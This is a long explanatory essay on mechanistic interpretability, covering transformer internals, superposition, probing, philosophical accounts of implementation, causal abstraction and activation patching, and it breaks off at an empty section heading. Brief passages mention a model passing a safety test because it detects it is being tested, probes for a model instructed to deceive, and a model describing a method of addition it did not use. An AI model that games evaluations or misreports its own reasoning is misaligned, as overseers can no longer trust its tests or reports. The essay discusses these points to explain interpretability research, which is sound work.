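# How a neural network reaches its answers: defining, finding, training and verifying the internal computation behind a model's reasoning

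## What happens inside a network between question and answer

A neural network is a computer program that turns an input into an output through a long series of multiplications and additions. A large language model has billions of multipliers, called weights. A training procedure, rather than a developer, normally sets the weights by adjusting them step by step until the outputs fit the training data. Developers can therefore list every operation the finished network carries out and still have little idea what the operations accomplish together. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of mechanistic interpretability, "We specify how models learn, but not what they learn." Researchers in that field try to recover a network's pathway, meaning the internal steps that lead from an input to an output and the causal links between those steps. This is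 hard partly because two networks can give the same answers through different pathways.

### From text to an answer

Nearly all current language models are transformers, an architecture introduced in 2017. A transformer first splits text into tokens, which may be words, pieces of words or groups of digits. How the text is split can affect the answer. For example, OpenAI's GPT-5 receives long numbers in groups of three digits, counted from the left, and *AI-rithmetic* (Bie, Dick and colleagues, 2026) found that it added long numbers more accurately when their number of digits was a multiple of three.

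Each token then becomes a vector, that is, a list of numbers. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running version of this vector the residual stream. Every token position has its own stream, with hundreds of numbers in a small model and up to tens of thousands in a large one. The model's layers read from the stream and add to it. Suppose the stream at some position holds just three numbers, (1, 0, 2). If the attention part of a layer adds (0, 3, 0) and the part after it, the MLP, adds (−1, 0, 1), the next layer receives (0, 3, 3). With h for the stream before the layer, and leaving out a rescaling step called layer normalisation:

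new h = h + Attn(h) + MLP(h + Attn(h))

Each layer only adds to the stream, so the stream at any depth equals the original token vector plus the outputs of all earlier components. Researchers can therefore split a model's computation into contributions from separate parts.

Each layer has several attention heads, which move information between positions. A head computes a "query" vector for the current position and a "key" vector for each position it can read, then multiplies the query with the keys to get shares that sum to one. In "The capital of France is", a head at the last word might give "France" a share of 0.9. The head also computes a third vector, the "value", for each position, averages the values according to the shares, and adds the result to the stream at the current position. This brings information about France to the position where the model has to produce the next word.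 Elhage and colleagues stress that where a head reads is separable from what it copies.

The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) works on one position at a time. It typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has numbers. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the stream, passes it through a simple nonlinear function (the classic one turns negative numbers into zero) and adds a fixed vector, scaled by the result, back to the stream. After the last layer, a matrix converts the stream at the last position into a score for every token in the vocabulary. The model picks a token with a high score, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

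The weights stay the same from one question to the next. The activations are the values that the streams, heads and neurons take while the model processes a particular input, and any trace of a pathway has to appear in them.

### Directions, and more features than neurons

A feature is a property of the input, or of the computation, that the network represents. Many features seem to lie along directions, meaning fixed combinations of many numbers, rather than in single neurons. For example, in a stream of two numbers, the direction (0.6, 0.8) might stand for "plural". We measure how plural an activation is by multiplying each of its numbers by the matching number in the direction and adding the results. If "cats" has the activation (5, 5), the result is 3 + 4 = 7. If "cat" has (6, −2), it is 3.6 − 1.6 = 2. The first number alone would rank "cat" as more plural than "cats". Adding a positive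 multiple of (0.6, 0.8) to the activation of "cat" should make the model treat the word as more plural.

According to the linear representation hypothesis, networks represent features as directions like this one. Early evidence came from word vectors, where "king" minus "queen" is close to "man" minus "woman". But the pattern doesn't always hold. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) report in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* that one well-known set of word vectors solved 75% of such analogies on one test and under 30% on a larger one. The strong version of the hypothesis, that all features are directions, looks false. Several language models arrange the days of the week in a circle, which keeps consecutive days close together, whereas a line would put the first and last days far apart. The weak version, that some features are directions, is well supported but almost impossible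 to refute. Lee and colleagues conclude that a claim of linearity is testable only if it specifies the model, layer, feature and dataset. That seems right, and it means that a result about sentiment in one model's middle layers lends little support to a claim about deception in another's.

Directions also allow a network to store more features than it has neurons, which is called superposition. Two numbers can hold three features if their directions are 120 degrees apart: A at (1, 0), B at (−0.5, 0.87) and C at (−0.5, −0.87). When only A is active, the readings are 1 for A and −0.5 for B and C, and setting negative readings to zero leaves only A. When A and B are both active, their vectors add up to (0.5, 0.87), which reads as 0.5 for A, 0.5 for B and −1 for C. The readings for A and B are weaker, but they still correctly show which features are active. When all three are active, the vectors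 cancel to (0, 0), which is the same as when nothing is active, so the network cannot distinguish the two cases. Superposition therefore works only while few features are active at once.

*How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) calculates how many neurons are needed to store m features when at most k are ever active together. If later layers must read each feature with a weighted sum, a number of neurons on the order of k² log m is enough, and the paper proves that this number cannot be made much smaller. The number of features can therefore grow exponentially with the number of neurons, but doubling the number active at once roughly quadruples the neurons needed. With an arbitrary decoding method, the requirement grows only in proportion to k, so a feature can be stored linearly even when a weighted sum can't recover it.

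As a result, single neurons respond to several unrelated things, which makes a network harder to inspect. In the example above, the first number changes with all three features. Such mixed neurons are common in real models, but Barez and colleagues caution that they can also arise even when a network has enough room, so their presence does not prove superposition.

### Two adders

Two hypothetical programs are meant to add whole numbers. The first stores a table of all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. It takes the last two digits of each number and looks up their sum. The second adds column by column from the right, as children learn at school, and carries a 1 whenever a column's total exceeds 9. For 36 + 59, both output 95. They agree on every pair of numbers below 100, so a tester who draws problems only from that range can't tell them apart by their answers. For 128 + 45, the second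 program outputs 173, while the first looks up 28 + 45 and outputs 73.

The column adder and the table adder already work differently on 36 + 59. The column adder computes 6 + 9 = 15, sets a carry of 1 and then computes 3 + 5 + 1 = 9. Changing that carry to 0 would change its output to 85, but the table adder has no carry to change.

The philosopher Saul Kripke built a sceptical argument on the same gap. He defined "quus", an operation that equals addition when both numbers are below 57 and otherwise gives 5. If someone has only ever added numbers below 57, their past answers fit "plus" and "quus" equally well, and nothing in those answers makes 125 the right answer to 68 + 57. In *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization*, Barman, Naim and Asher (2026) apply this argument to language models, with training data in place of past answers. The models they tested added numbers almost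 perfectly at the lengths they had trained on, but their accuracy collapsed on longer ones. With six published remedies, the collapse came at greater lengths but still occurred. They argue that a model that had learned the rule should get worse only gradually as numbers grow, if at all.

Wider testing helps only up to a point because it can still miss rare cases. *Increasing Trust in Language Models through the Reuse of Verified Circuits* (2024) notes that there are ten billion ways to add two five-digit numbers, and that the hardest kind, such as 55555 + 44445, where a carry runs through every column, makes up 0.002% of them. In a November 2026 case described in *Don't Train It, Write It* (2026), an AI agent wrote addition directly into the weights of two small language models. In all ten official sessions, the result scored 100% on 3,000 hidden problems with numbers of up to 30 digits.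 Yet the agent's reports on all ten list a weakness, which came to light because someone knew how the adder worked. The answer can be wrong when five to eight neighbouring columns each have digits that sum to 9. Such a column passes an incoming carry along, so the correct digit depends on a column further to the right than the added layers take into account. With random digits, five given columns all sum to 9 about once in 100,000 problems.

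Testing a network's outputs sometimes cannot reveal how it computes them. *The price of knowing how a network computes* (2026) describes a network with feedback loops and a simple one-way chain whose outputs, at a chosen delay after the input, depend on the input in exactly the same way. Every network with feedback has such a one-way counterpart. No number of trials that set the input and read the output at that delay can distinguish the two, but recording a single interior unit can.

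How a model reaches its answers affects how it will handle new requests. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann et al., 2024) gives the example of a model that refuses a toxic request. If the refusal depends on a representation of toxicity, it will probably carry over to new requests. If it depends on the mention of particular demographic groups, which often accompanies toxicity, the model will refuse harmless questions and answer some harmful ones. A test set in which toxicity and these mentions always occur together cannot reveal the problem. How a model reaches its answers also affects how far we can trust it, since it may pass a safety test because it detects that it is being tested.

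A model's outputs, especially its wrong answers, give some evidence of how it computed them. Bie and colleagues asked leading models from 2025 to add pairs of numbers with 1 to 100 digits. Accuracy fell as the numbers grew, and in most errors the model had either shifted one number sideways relative to the other or mishandled a carry in a column that summed to 9 or 10. These two kinds of error accounted for 92.4% of the errors of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and 62.9% of GPT-5's. One would expect them from a model that does something like column addition unreliably, not from one that looks up answers in a table.

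Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One path computed the rough size of the answer while a parallel path computed the last digit exactly, and the two combined to give 95. The model used neither a table of sums nor the addition method taught in school. The researchers say their tracing method captures only a fraction of the model's total computation.

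### Present, used and written out

It helps to distinguish a network's architecture, the information present in its activations, the information it uses, and the reasoning it writes. The architecture specifies how many layers and heads the network has and how their outputs are combined. It doesn't determine the method the network uses, because the same transformer can add by looking up a table or by working column by column, depending on its weights. Information is present in the activations if an observer can compute it from them. The network uses that information if changing it would change the output. Written reasoning is text that the model produces token by token. When Anthropic's researchers asked Claude how it had added 36 and 59, it described carrying the 1. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain sums from people's written explanations and learned to do them separately.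 Chain of thought, the working that many models write out before an answer, may also fail to describe how the model reached the answer.

Researchers usually use a linear probe to find out what information is present in a network's activations. They run many inputs through the network, record the activations at one layer, label each input with the property of interest and train a classifier to predict the label from a weighted sum of the activations. If the classifier predicts the label accurately on new inputs, the property is linearly readable at that layer.

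A probe can correctly predict carries from the table adder's internal state, even though the adder never carries. To find the right row and column, the adder must hold the last digits of both numbers, here 6 and 9. A probe that adds these digits and subtracts 9.5 gets 5.5, and the positive result indicates a carry. For 32 + 54 it gets −3.5, which indicates no carry. The probe is always right because it does the arithmetic itself. A standard safeguard, which Barez and colleagues credit to Hewitt and Liang, is to train the same probe on random labels and measure how much worse it does. This detects probes powerful enough to memorise their examples, but it would not detect this one, which is far too simple to fit random labels and would pass with a high score.

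In real networks, too, the information a probe can read from an activation can differ from the information the network uses. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, studied a vision transformer, which treats patches of an image as tokens, trained to count shapes on a grid. They compared probes with activation patching, which replaces an activation with the one from a run on another input. In the final layers, probes read the total count from the patches containing shapes with over 90% accuracy, yet replacing those activations did not change the model's answer. In the middle layers, the probes did poorly, but replacing the activation of a square in a one-shape picture with that of the same square in a two-shape picture changed the answer from 1 to 2.

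In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) found a less complete separation between the features a probe uses and those that affect the answer in Google's language model Gemma-2-9B. They took a probe that predicts whether the model will answer "true" or "false" when instructed to deceive, and broke its direction down into smaller feature directions. Only about 12% of the features the probe weighted most were also among those to which the model's answer was most sensitive. Deleting these shared features flipped up to 27% of answers, compared with 6% for the same number of features that only the probe relied on and 1% for random ones. When the researchers chose the features on one half of the data and tested them on the other, deleting the shared features still flipped more answers, but the gap narrowed to 12.2% against 8.5%.

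A failed probe also proves little, because the network may represent the information in a form the probe doesn't test for. Lee and colleagues describe a small model trained on records of Othello games. Linear probes for whether a stone was black or white reached only 62 to 75% accuracy, but probes for whether it belonged to the player about to move reached 99%.

To show that a network uses a piece of information, researchers therefore have to change that information and see whether the output changes. Anthropic's researchers did this with a model that was asked for the capital of the state where Dallas is located. They found that features for Texas were active as the model arrived at "Austin". When they swapped in the features for California, the model's output changed to "Sacramento". If deleting information changes nothing, that is weaker evidence that the network doesn't use it, because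 the network may hold a second copy elsewhere.

This leaves three questions. The first is what counts as the pathway, since a network does far more arithmetic than any explanation could include. Most answers start from causal models, which describe the effects of interventions. The second is how researchers can find a pathway in a network nobody designed and check that they have found the right one. The third is whether training, which ordinarily rewards only the output, can also shape the pathway that produces it.

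## What it takes for a network to run an algorithm

The column adder and the table adder are written programs, so we can read their steps directly. A trained network has only its weights, so we need a standard for deciding whether its multiplications and additions amount to carrying a 1. Philosophers of mind faced a similar question about brains. If thinking is a kind of computation, what makes a physical object carry out, or "implement", one computation and not another?

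### Rocks, walls and separate parts

An early answer is that an object implements a computation as long as we can map its physical states to the computation's states so that one sequence mirrors the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems* traces this answer to Hilary Putnam's papers of the 1960s. In an appendix to *Representation and Reality* (1988), Putnam offered a proof that, by this standard, even a rock implements every finite automaton, a simple machine that moves between a fixed number of states according to a table of rules.

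Suppose we compare a machine that alternates between states A and B with a rock between 12:00 and 12:07. The rock is never in exactly the same total state twice, because radiation and gravity from its surroundings keep changing it. We can label its states in the seven successive minutes s1 to s7. If we define a as "s1, s3, s5 or s7" and b as "s2, s4 or s6", the rock passes through a, b, a, b, a, b, a, just as the machine passes through A, B, A, B, A, B, A. Grouping the rock's states differently matches it to other machines. If implementing an algorithm requires only such a match, then it is uninformative to say that a brain or a network runs some algorithm, because the rock runs it too.

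In his 1990 address *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*, John Searle said that the wall behind him was running the word processor Wordstar, because some pattern in its molecules' movements has the same structure as the program. He thought a tighter definition of running a program, such as one requiring causal relations between the program's states, could probably block this result. His deeper objection was that nothing in physics makes a state a 0 or a 1. Observers assign these roles, so in his view there is no fact about which program a brain runs.

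Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, replied that Putnam had matched the rock to only a single run of the machine. A real machine in state A reliably goes to state B, but a small change in the rock's surroundings could have put the rock in a different state. The machine's table may also have rules for states C and D, which this run never reached, and the rock would need states that would have followed those rules.

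Chalmers then showed that these extra requirements are easy to meet. For automata without inputs, any object with a reliable clock and a dial meets them, where a dial is a part that stays in whatever position someone sets it to. For automata with inputs, a dial and a record of all past inputs are enough, provided the object gives the right outputs. Suppose one machine outputs 0 whatever it receives, and another works out whether each input is prime and then outputs 0 in either case. By this definition, the first machine would also test for primes if it had a dial and an input record. The definition accepts almost any internal process that gives the right outputs, even though the internal process is what separates the two adders.

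Chalmers's remedy was to divide each state into components, like the squares of a tape, and give each component its own rule. He called the result a combinatorial state automaton. A physical system implements the automaton only if each component corresponds to a separate region of the system and the rules hold for every combination of component values, including combinations that no actual run produces. Keeping an input record in every region no longer helps, because if someone changed one region, the others would still follow their own records, whereas the automaton's rules would usually require them to respond to the change.

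Chalmers admitted that this was imperfect. A system would still pass if each region recorded the state of all the regions at every step. A system with three regions would triple in size at each step, and after 100 steps it would be about 5 × 10⁴⁷ times its original size. No such system will ever exist, but he thought a good definition should still exclude it. The demand for separate regions may also be too strict, since a computer with virtual memory keeps a value wherever there is free space. This is a much bigger concern for neural networks, because their features often lie along directions that share neurons.

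Chalmers conceded to Searle that every object implements some automata and that an observer can choose which of them to talk about. But whether an object implements a given complex automaton is still a matter of fact, and very few objects do.

Some philosophers think even that concession is too generous. Gualtiero Piccinini's mechanistic account, as the *Review of Physical Computation* describes it, explains computation by a system's components, their functions and their organisation. The Brains Blog's *Does Computation Require Representation?* (2015) defends that account and objects that mapping views still imply that everything computes, even with causal conditions added. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Piccinini and Neal Anderson returned to mappings in 2024 with a stricter condition: the physical state must reveal neither more nor less about the course of the computation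 than the computational state does. Suppose a rock warms steadily in the sun and we label its successive temperatures 0, 1, 0, 1. We can tell from the temperature how far the run has got, but not from a 0 or 1 alone, so the rock fails the condition. The dispute matters less for artificial networks, because nobody doubts that a network computes something. The difficulty is to say which algorithm it runs.

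### Causal models

*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) keeps Chalmers's idea that an implementation mirrors the causal structure of the computation, and makes it precise with causal models. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) gives the full mathematics.

A causal model consists of variables, the values each variable can take, and a function for each variable, called its mechanism, which computes its value from those of other variables. The running example has four inputs, A1 to A4, each 0 or 1. It asks whether two pairs are alike in being the same or different:

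B1 = 1 if A1 = A2, otherwise 0  
B2 = 1 if A3 = A4, otherwise 0  
C = 1 if B1 = B2, otherwise 0

The answer C is 1, or "yes", for (1, 1, 0, 0), where both pairs match, and for (1, 0, 0, 1), where neither does. It is 0, or "no", for (1, 1, 0, 1). Psychologists use versions of this task with shapes and faces to test abstract reasoning in children and animals. When the inputs are 0s and 1s, the answer is "yes" exactly when the number of 1s is even. A system could therefore get every answer right by counting 1s, or by comparing A1 with A3 and A2 with A4, without ever comparing the members of a pair.

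A hard intervention replaces a variable's mechanism with a constant. If we set B1 to 0 on the input (1, 1, 0, 0), B1 no longer depends on A1 and A2. B2 is still 1, so C changes from 1 to 0. Changing the carry in the column adder was also a hard intervention. A neural network is a causal model too, with its units as variables and its weighted sums as mechanisms, so we can compare a network and an algorithm in the same terms.

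Not everyone accepts that computational explanations are causal. Geiger, Harding and Icard cite Piccinini's 2015 book as a dissenting view, though it explains computation by components and their organisation, which is close to a causal explanation. *Limitative computational explanations* (2023) discusses a clearer exception, explanations of why a problem cannot be solved. For example, no algorithm can decide, for every formula of first-order logic, whether it is a theorem. The reason is a mathematical proof, which no intervention on a particular machine would reveal. The causal account therefore doesn't cover every computational explanation, but how a given network got from an input to an answer still looks like a causal question.

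### When an algorithm describes a network correctly

Let L be the detailed, low-level model (the network) and H the simple, high-level one (the algorithm). Comparing them takes two translations. The map τ turns states of the network into states of the algorithm, and the map ω turns interventions on the network into interventions on the algorithm. H is an exact transformation of L if, for every intervention i that ω covers,

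τ(Run(L_i)) = Run(H_ω(i))

On the left side of the formula, we intervene on the network, let it run and translate the resulting state. On the right, we translate the intervention first and then run the algorithm. Both sides must give the same state. If we only set the inputs and compared the outputs, any network with correct answers would satisfy the formula. The condition is stricter when i changes something in the middle of the network. The maps may leave out some network states and interventions, but every state and intervention of the algorithm needs a counterpart in the network. Putnam's rock fails this requirement because it had no counterpart for states that the run never reached.

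A constructive abstraction is an exact transformation in which each variable of the algorithm has its own group of network units, and the groups don't overlap. For each group, a rule converts the units' values into a value of the variable. The abstraction ignores units outside these groups. The groups correspond to Chalmers's separate regions.

### A network that compares pairs

Geiger, Harding and Icard give a handmade network for the pairs task. ReLU is the function that turns negative numbers into zero and leaves others alone. The first hidden layer has four units:

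h1 = ReLU(x1 − x2), h2 = ReLU(x2 − x1)  
h3 = ReLU(x3 − x4), h4 = ReLU(x4 − x3)

At most one of h1 and h2 is above zero, and their sum is the distance between the first two inputs, a = |x1 − x2|. In the same way, h3 + h4 gives b = |x3 − x4|. The second hidden layer computes ReLU(a − b), ReLU(b − a), a and b. The last layer weights these by 1, 1, −0.99 and −0.99, so that

output = ReLU(|a − b| − 0.99(a + b))

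An output of zero means "yes" and anything above zero means "no". The term |a − b| would be enough by itself for inputs of 0 and 1, but other numbers require the subtraction. For example, the pairs (0, 2) and (0, 5) are alike because both contain two different numbers, but |a − b| is 3, which would mean "no". Subtracting 0.99 × 7 = 6.93 makes the result negative, and ReLU turns it into zero, which means "yes".

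To match the algorithm to this network, we pair each A with the corresponding x. We assign h1 and h2 to B1, which is 1 ("same") when their values are equal and 0 ("different") when they are not, and we assign h3 and h4 to B2 in the same way. C is 1 when the output is zero. We leave the second hidden layer unassigned. We get from the network to the algorithm by ignoring some units, merging others into one variable, and merging values such as (1, 0) and (0, 1), which both mean "different". Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues prove that these three operations are enough to build any alignment of this kind.

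An interchange intervention tests the match between the network and the algorithm by applying activation patching to both. Each runs on one input, the base, with some of its values replaced by the matching values from another input, the source. For example, if the base is (1, 1, 0, 1) and the source is (1, 0, 0, 0), the intervention on the network can replace the values of the first pair's units with their values from the source run.

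| Run | h1, h2 | h3, h4 | a | b | Network's output | B1 | B2 | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0, 0 | 0, 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.01 (no) | 1 | 0 | 0 (no) |
| Source | 1, 0 | 0, 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.01 (no) | 0 | 1 | 0 (no) |
| Base with h1, h2 from source | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 (yes) | 0 | 0 | 1 (yes) |

In the last row, the network computes 0 − 0.99 × 2 = −1.98, which ReLU turns into zero. Both original runs gave "no", so the "yes" can only come from combining the source's first pair with the base's second pair, as the algorithm does.

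A single success could be luck, but we can check every case in this network. With inputs of 0 and 1, a and b are each 0 or 1 whatever we swap in. The network outputs 0 when they are equal and 0.01 when they aren't, so it always agrees with the algorithm. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues built a larger network for the same task, with three shapes in place of the two digits, and provide code that confirms the match. That network has 81 possible inputs, which gives 531,441 combinations of a base and two sources.

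The match covers only hidden values that some input produces. No input makes h1 and h2 both equal to 1. If someone set both to 1 by hand, the rule "equal means same" would classify the pair as the same, but the network would compute a = 2 and classify it as different. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues avoid this conflict by leaving the rule undefined for such values. This is reasonable for describing what the network does with its normal inputs, but it means we can't infer anything from a perfect match about internal states that arise only through tampering or from inputs that nobody included.

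### Describing the same network with other variables

Training rarely gives each variable its own units. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues illustrate the problem with a small model that computes whether two inputs, X1 and X2, are both 1. Its two hidden units hold the inputs after a rotation by 20 degrees. On the input (1, 1) the units are about 1.28 and 0.60, and on (0, 1) they are 0.34 and 0.94. Suppose a researcher wants to change X1 from 1 to 0 and leave X2 alone. Copying only the first unit from the (0, 1) run gives 0.34 and 0.60, which corresponds to X1 = 0.12 and X2 = 0.68, so X2 has changed too and neither value is 0 or 1. The researcher has to undo the rotation, change X1 and rotate again, which gives the intended 0.34 and 0.94.

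A translation generalises this step. It is a reversible map that describes every state of a model using new variables. It therefore loses no information, and it determines the mechanisms of the new variables. A hard intervention on a new variable corresponds to an operation on the old ones, which often changes several mechanisms together. These operations must still behave like ordinary interventions. Changing two different variables must give the same result in either order, and a later change to a variable must override an earlier one.

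An algorithm is an abstraction-under-translation of a network if it is a constructive abstraction of some translation of the network. Geiger, Harding and Icard propose this as a necessary condition for a system to implement an algorithm. They report that, in a network trained on the pairs task, researchers found no grouping of hidden units that matched the algorithm, but did find a match after rotating one hidden layer. The method that finds such rotations is called distributed alignment search.

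Superposition can also prevent us from changing features independently. In the earlier example of three features stored in two numbers, the three readings always sum to zero, so setting two of them fixes the third. No rotation can produce three variables that we can change independently. *Causal Abstractions, Categorically Unified* (Englberger and Dhami, 2025) uses category theory, a general mathematics of structure, to loosen the definition enough to allow such cases.

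### A circuit that matches only under contrived interventions

Translations rescue the definition from being too strict, but they may also make it too lenient. Geiger, Harding and Icard give the example of a circuit they call M*, which computes the same function from the same inputs:

D1 = 1 if A1 = A2, otherwise 0  
D2 = 1 if the two pairs are alike, otherwise 0  
C = D2

D2 computes the final answer directly from the four inputs, C copies that answer, and no other variable depends on D1. On the base input (1, 1, 0, 1), D1 is 1 and D2 is 0. On the source input (1, 0, 0, 0), D1 is 0. Copying D1's value from the source run into the base run leaves the output at "no", although the same intervention changes the algorithm's output to "yes".

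Yet a translation turns M* into the algorithm exactly. Let B1 be D1, and let B2 be 1 if D1 equals D2 and 0 otherwise. On the base input, D1 and D2 differ, so B2 is 0, as it should be, since the second pair, 0 and 1, doesn't match. The map is reversible and works for every input. The problem is that setting B1 requires changing how D2 is computed as well as setting D1. To set B1 to 0, we set D1 to 0 and make D2 equal to 1 if A3 and A4 differ and 0 otherwise. To set B1 to 1, we set D1 to 1 and make D2 equal to 1 if A3 and A4 match and 0 otherwise. With these changes, M* responds just as the algorithm does.

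Geiger, Harding and Icard are inclined to say that M* runs the algorithm in a minimal sense, because the interventions give complete control over the circuit, can be combined freely, and can be used to answer every "what if" question about the algorithm. They grant that many people will feel M* doesn't really run it, and attribute this feeling to a sense that describing M* this way would explain little about how it succeeds.

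The case against seems stronger if we are asking about pathways. Each new mechanism for D2 computes the answer the algorithm would give, so the experimenter supplies the step that the circuit was supposed to contain. We could also delete D1 without changing any answer, whereas the algorithm needs B1. M* as described computes its output without a separate comparison of the first pair. A closer look at how D2 gets its value might reveal such a comparison, but that would be a finding about a more detailed model. The example also shows why it matters so much which translations are permitted. With no limit on them, every network provably implements every algorithm under mild conditions. Geiger, Harding and Icard look to behaviour on new inputs for a stricter standard.

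### Imperfect matches

Trained networks rarely match an algorithm perfectly, so researchers need to measure how close they come. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues define approximate abstraction by three choices: how to score the difference between the network's translated state and the algorithm's state, how likely each intervention is, and how to combine the scores, for example by taking the average or the worst case. The most common version is interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), the share of interchange interventions after which the network and the algorithm give the same output.

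The handmade network shows how much these choices matter. Its formula works for two unequal pairs as long as neither distance is more than 199 times the other. For (0, 200) and (0, 1), it computes 199 − 0.99 × 201 = 0.01 and wrongly answers "no". If the inputs are whole numbers from 0 to 199, this error never occurs and IIA is 100%. If they are random whole numbers from 0 to 1,000, it occurs about once in 200 cases and IIA is about 99.5%. A worst-case measure would count the second result as a failure, which may well be right for a safety claim, because an average can hide the inputs that matter.

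A score also needs a baseline. Suppose someone proposes that D1 in M* plays the role of B1 and tests this by copying D1 between randomly chosen inputs. The circuit's output never changes. The algorithm's output also stays the same half the time, when the members of the first pair match in both the base and the source or differ in both. A variable with no effect on the output therefore scores 50%.

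### What an internal state represents

People who explain a network by an algorithm usually also say what the network's internal states represent. If A3 and A4 are the expressions on two faces, we would naturally say that B2 represents whether the faces have the same expression. Geiger, Harding and Icard adopt three criteria from earlier work by Harding for when a state represents a property. The state must carry information about the property, the system must use that information for the task, and the state must be able to misrepresent the property.

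B2 meets all three. It is 1 exactly when the expressions match, and the answer depends on it. If both faces are smiling and we set B2 to 0, its value is wrong and the final answer is usually wrong too (always, if B1 is correct). On this account, units in a network inherit their content from the variable they correspond to, so in the handmade network h3 and h4 together represent whether the expressions match. D1 in M* carries perfect information about the first pair but fails the test of use, as does the carry that a probe reads out of the table adder. If we still say that M* represents the first pair through the translated variable B1, no particular state of the circuit has that content. Geiger, Harding and Icard say that we would then have to identify the representation with the operation that sets B1, which is very different from what people normally mean by an internal state.

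Misrepresentation is the hardest criterion to apply to a trained network. Suppose a network matches the algorithm except on one pair of different faces, where its units take the values that normally mean "same" and it gives the wrong answer. We can say that the network mistook the faces for the same only if we prefer this algorithm to a slightly different one, with the exception written into the rule for B2. That second algorithm matches the network perfectly, and by its rules the network made no mistake. Geiger, Harding and Icard suggest two possible grounds for preferring the first, simpler algorithm. It may predict more in general, or the larger system may treat the odd answer as an error and correct it, which would move the network towards the simpler rule. Both grounds depend on facts beyond the network's present responses to interventions.

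## Finding the parts of a network that produce an answer

Causal abstraction tests an algorithm that somebody has already proposed. For most things a language model does, nobody has a good candidate algorithm, so researchers often start by asking only which parts of the network the answer depends on.

Researchers draw the network as a graph. Each attention head and each MLP is a node, and an edge runs from one node to another when the first one's output is part of the second one's input. Since all components share the residual stream, almost every one has an edge to every later one. *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (2025) reports over 1.5 million edges in one model with 8 billion parameters. A circuit is a subgraph (a selection of these nodes and edges) that is thought to produce a particular behaviour. Barez and colleagues recount that the nodes were features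 in the 2020 research programme that popularised the term. Most work on language models has instead used whole heads and MLPs because they are easier to find.

### Switching parts off

A circuit can't run by itself, because its heads need input from the parts that were left out. Researchers therefore run the whole network and overwrite the outputs of the excluded parts, which is called ablation. They have to decide which values to use as replacements.

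Suppose a head outputs two numbers. The first is always 5 and signals to later layers that a name comes next. The second is 3 if the name is Mary and −3 if it is John. On a prompt where the answer is Mary, the head outputs (5, 3). Zero ablation replaces this with (0, 0), which removes both pieces of information. Mean ablation uses the average over many prompts, here (5, 0), which keeps the signal that a name comes next but removes the information about which name. Resample ablation, which is the same as activation patching, uses the output from another prompt, such as (5, −3), which indicates the wrong name.

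Wang, Variengien and colleagues found in *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) that zero ablation gave noisy results, perhaps because later layers rely on the average value of an activation. Mean and resample ablation keep whatever is constant across the chosen prompts, so they isolate the narrower task of choosing between names rather than predicting that a name comes next.

### A patching score

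The prompt "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" should continue with "Mary". If we change the second "John" to "Mary", the answer becomes "John". We can measure the model's preference by the difference between its logits (final scores) for the two names. The numbers below are invented.

| Run | Logit for Mary | Logit for John | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original prompt | 16 | 12 | 4 |
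| Changed prompt | 12 | 16 | −4 |
| Original prompt, one head's output from the changed prompt | 15 | 14 | 1 |
| Changed prompt, the same head's output from the original | 13 | 15.5 | −2.5 |

In the third row, patching one head lowers the difference from 4 to 1. The head's score is −3, or 37.5% of the full 8-point shift. Mueller and colleagues call such a score an indirect effect, meaning the change in the output when we alter one intermediate part and leave the input alone. In the last row, patching in the opposite direction recovers only 1.5 points, or 19%.

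Corrupting a part in a good run tests whether that part is necessary, and restoring it in a bad run tests whether it is sufficient. If an answer requires both part A and part B, corrupting either one ruins a good run, but restoring only one doesn't repair a bad run. If either part is enough on its own, restoring one repairs a bad run, but corrupting only one doesn't ruin a good run. A researcher who uses only one test can therefore miss important parts.

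Patching a head changes the input of everything after it, so we can't tell from the score how the effect reached the output. Path patching, which Wang and colleagues introduced, sends the head's replaced output only along chosen routes. For example, they sent it to the final logits through the residual stream and the MLPs, but not through other attention heads. If our head's effect fell from 3 points to 0.5 under this restriction, the head would probably be acting mostly through later heads.

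Attribution patching estimates a patching score without running the patched network. It uses the gradient, the rate at which the logit difference changes as each activation changes. If patching would change a head's output from (2, 1) to (0, 2) and the gradient is (1, −0.5), the estimate is −2 × 1 + 1 × (−0.5) = −2.5, close to the exact −3. The estimate can be very inaccurate when the logit difference doesn't change linearly with the activations. For example, if a later head gives nearly all its attention to one word, a small change barely affects it and the gradient is close to zero, even though a large change could redirect the attention completely. A common remedy, integrated gradients, averages the gradient over several points between the two runs.

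### Automated search

*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) describes ACDC (2023) as the simplest automatic method. ACDC starts at the output and works backwards, ablating one edge at a time. If the model's predictions change by less than a chosen threshold, it leaves the edge out; otherwise, it puts the edge back. This takes at least one run per edge. Exact patching scores require two runs per edge per prompt, according to *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2025). For 1.5 million edges and 100 prompts, that is 300 million runs.

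Edge attribution patching applies the gradient estimate to all edges together:

1. Run the original and the changed prompt and store all activations.
2. Make one backward pass to get the gradients.
3. Estimate every edge's score and average the scores over many prompts.
4. Keep the edges with the largest scores, positive or negative, and delete any that no longer connect to anything.
5. Run the model with all other edges ablated and compare its output with the full model's.

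The scoring takes two forward passes and one backward pass per prompt, regardless of the number of edges. Other methods, such as edge pruning, use gradient descent to learn which edges to keep.

### The indirect-object circuit

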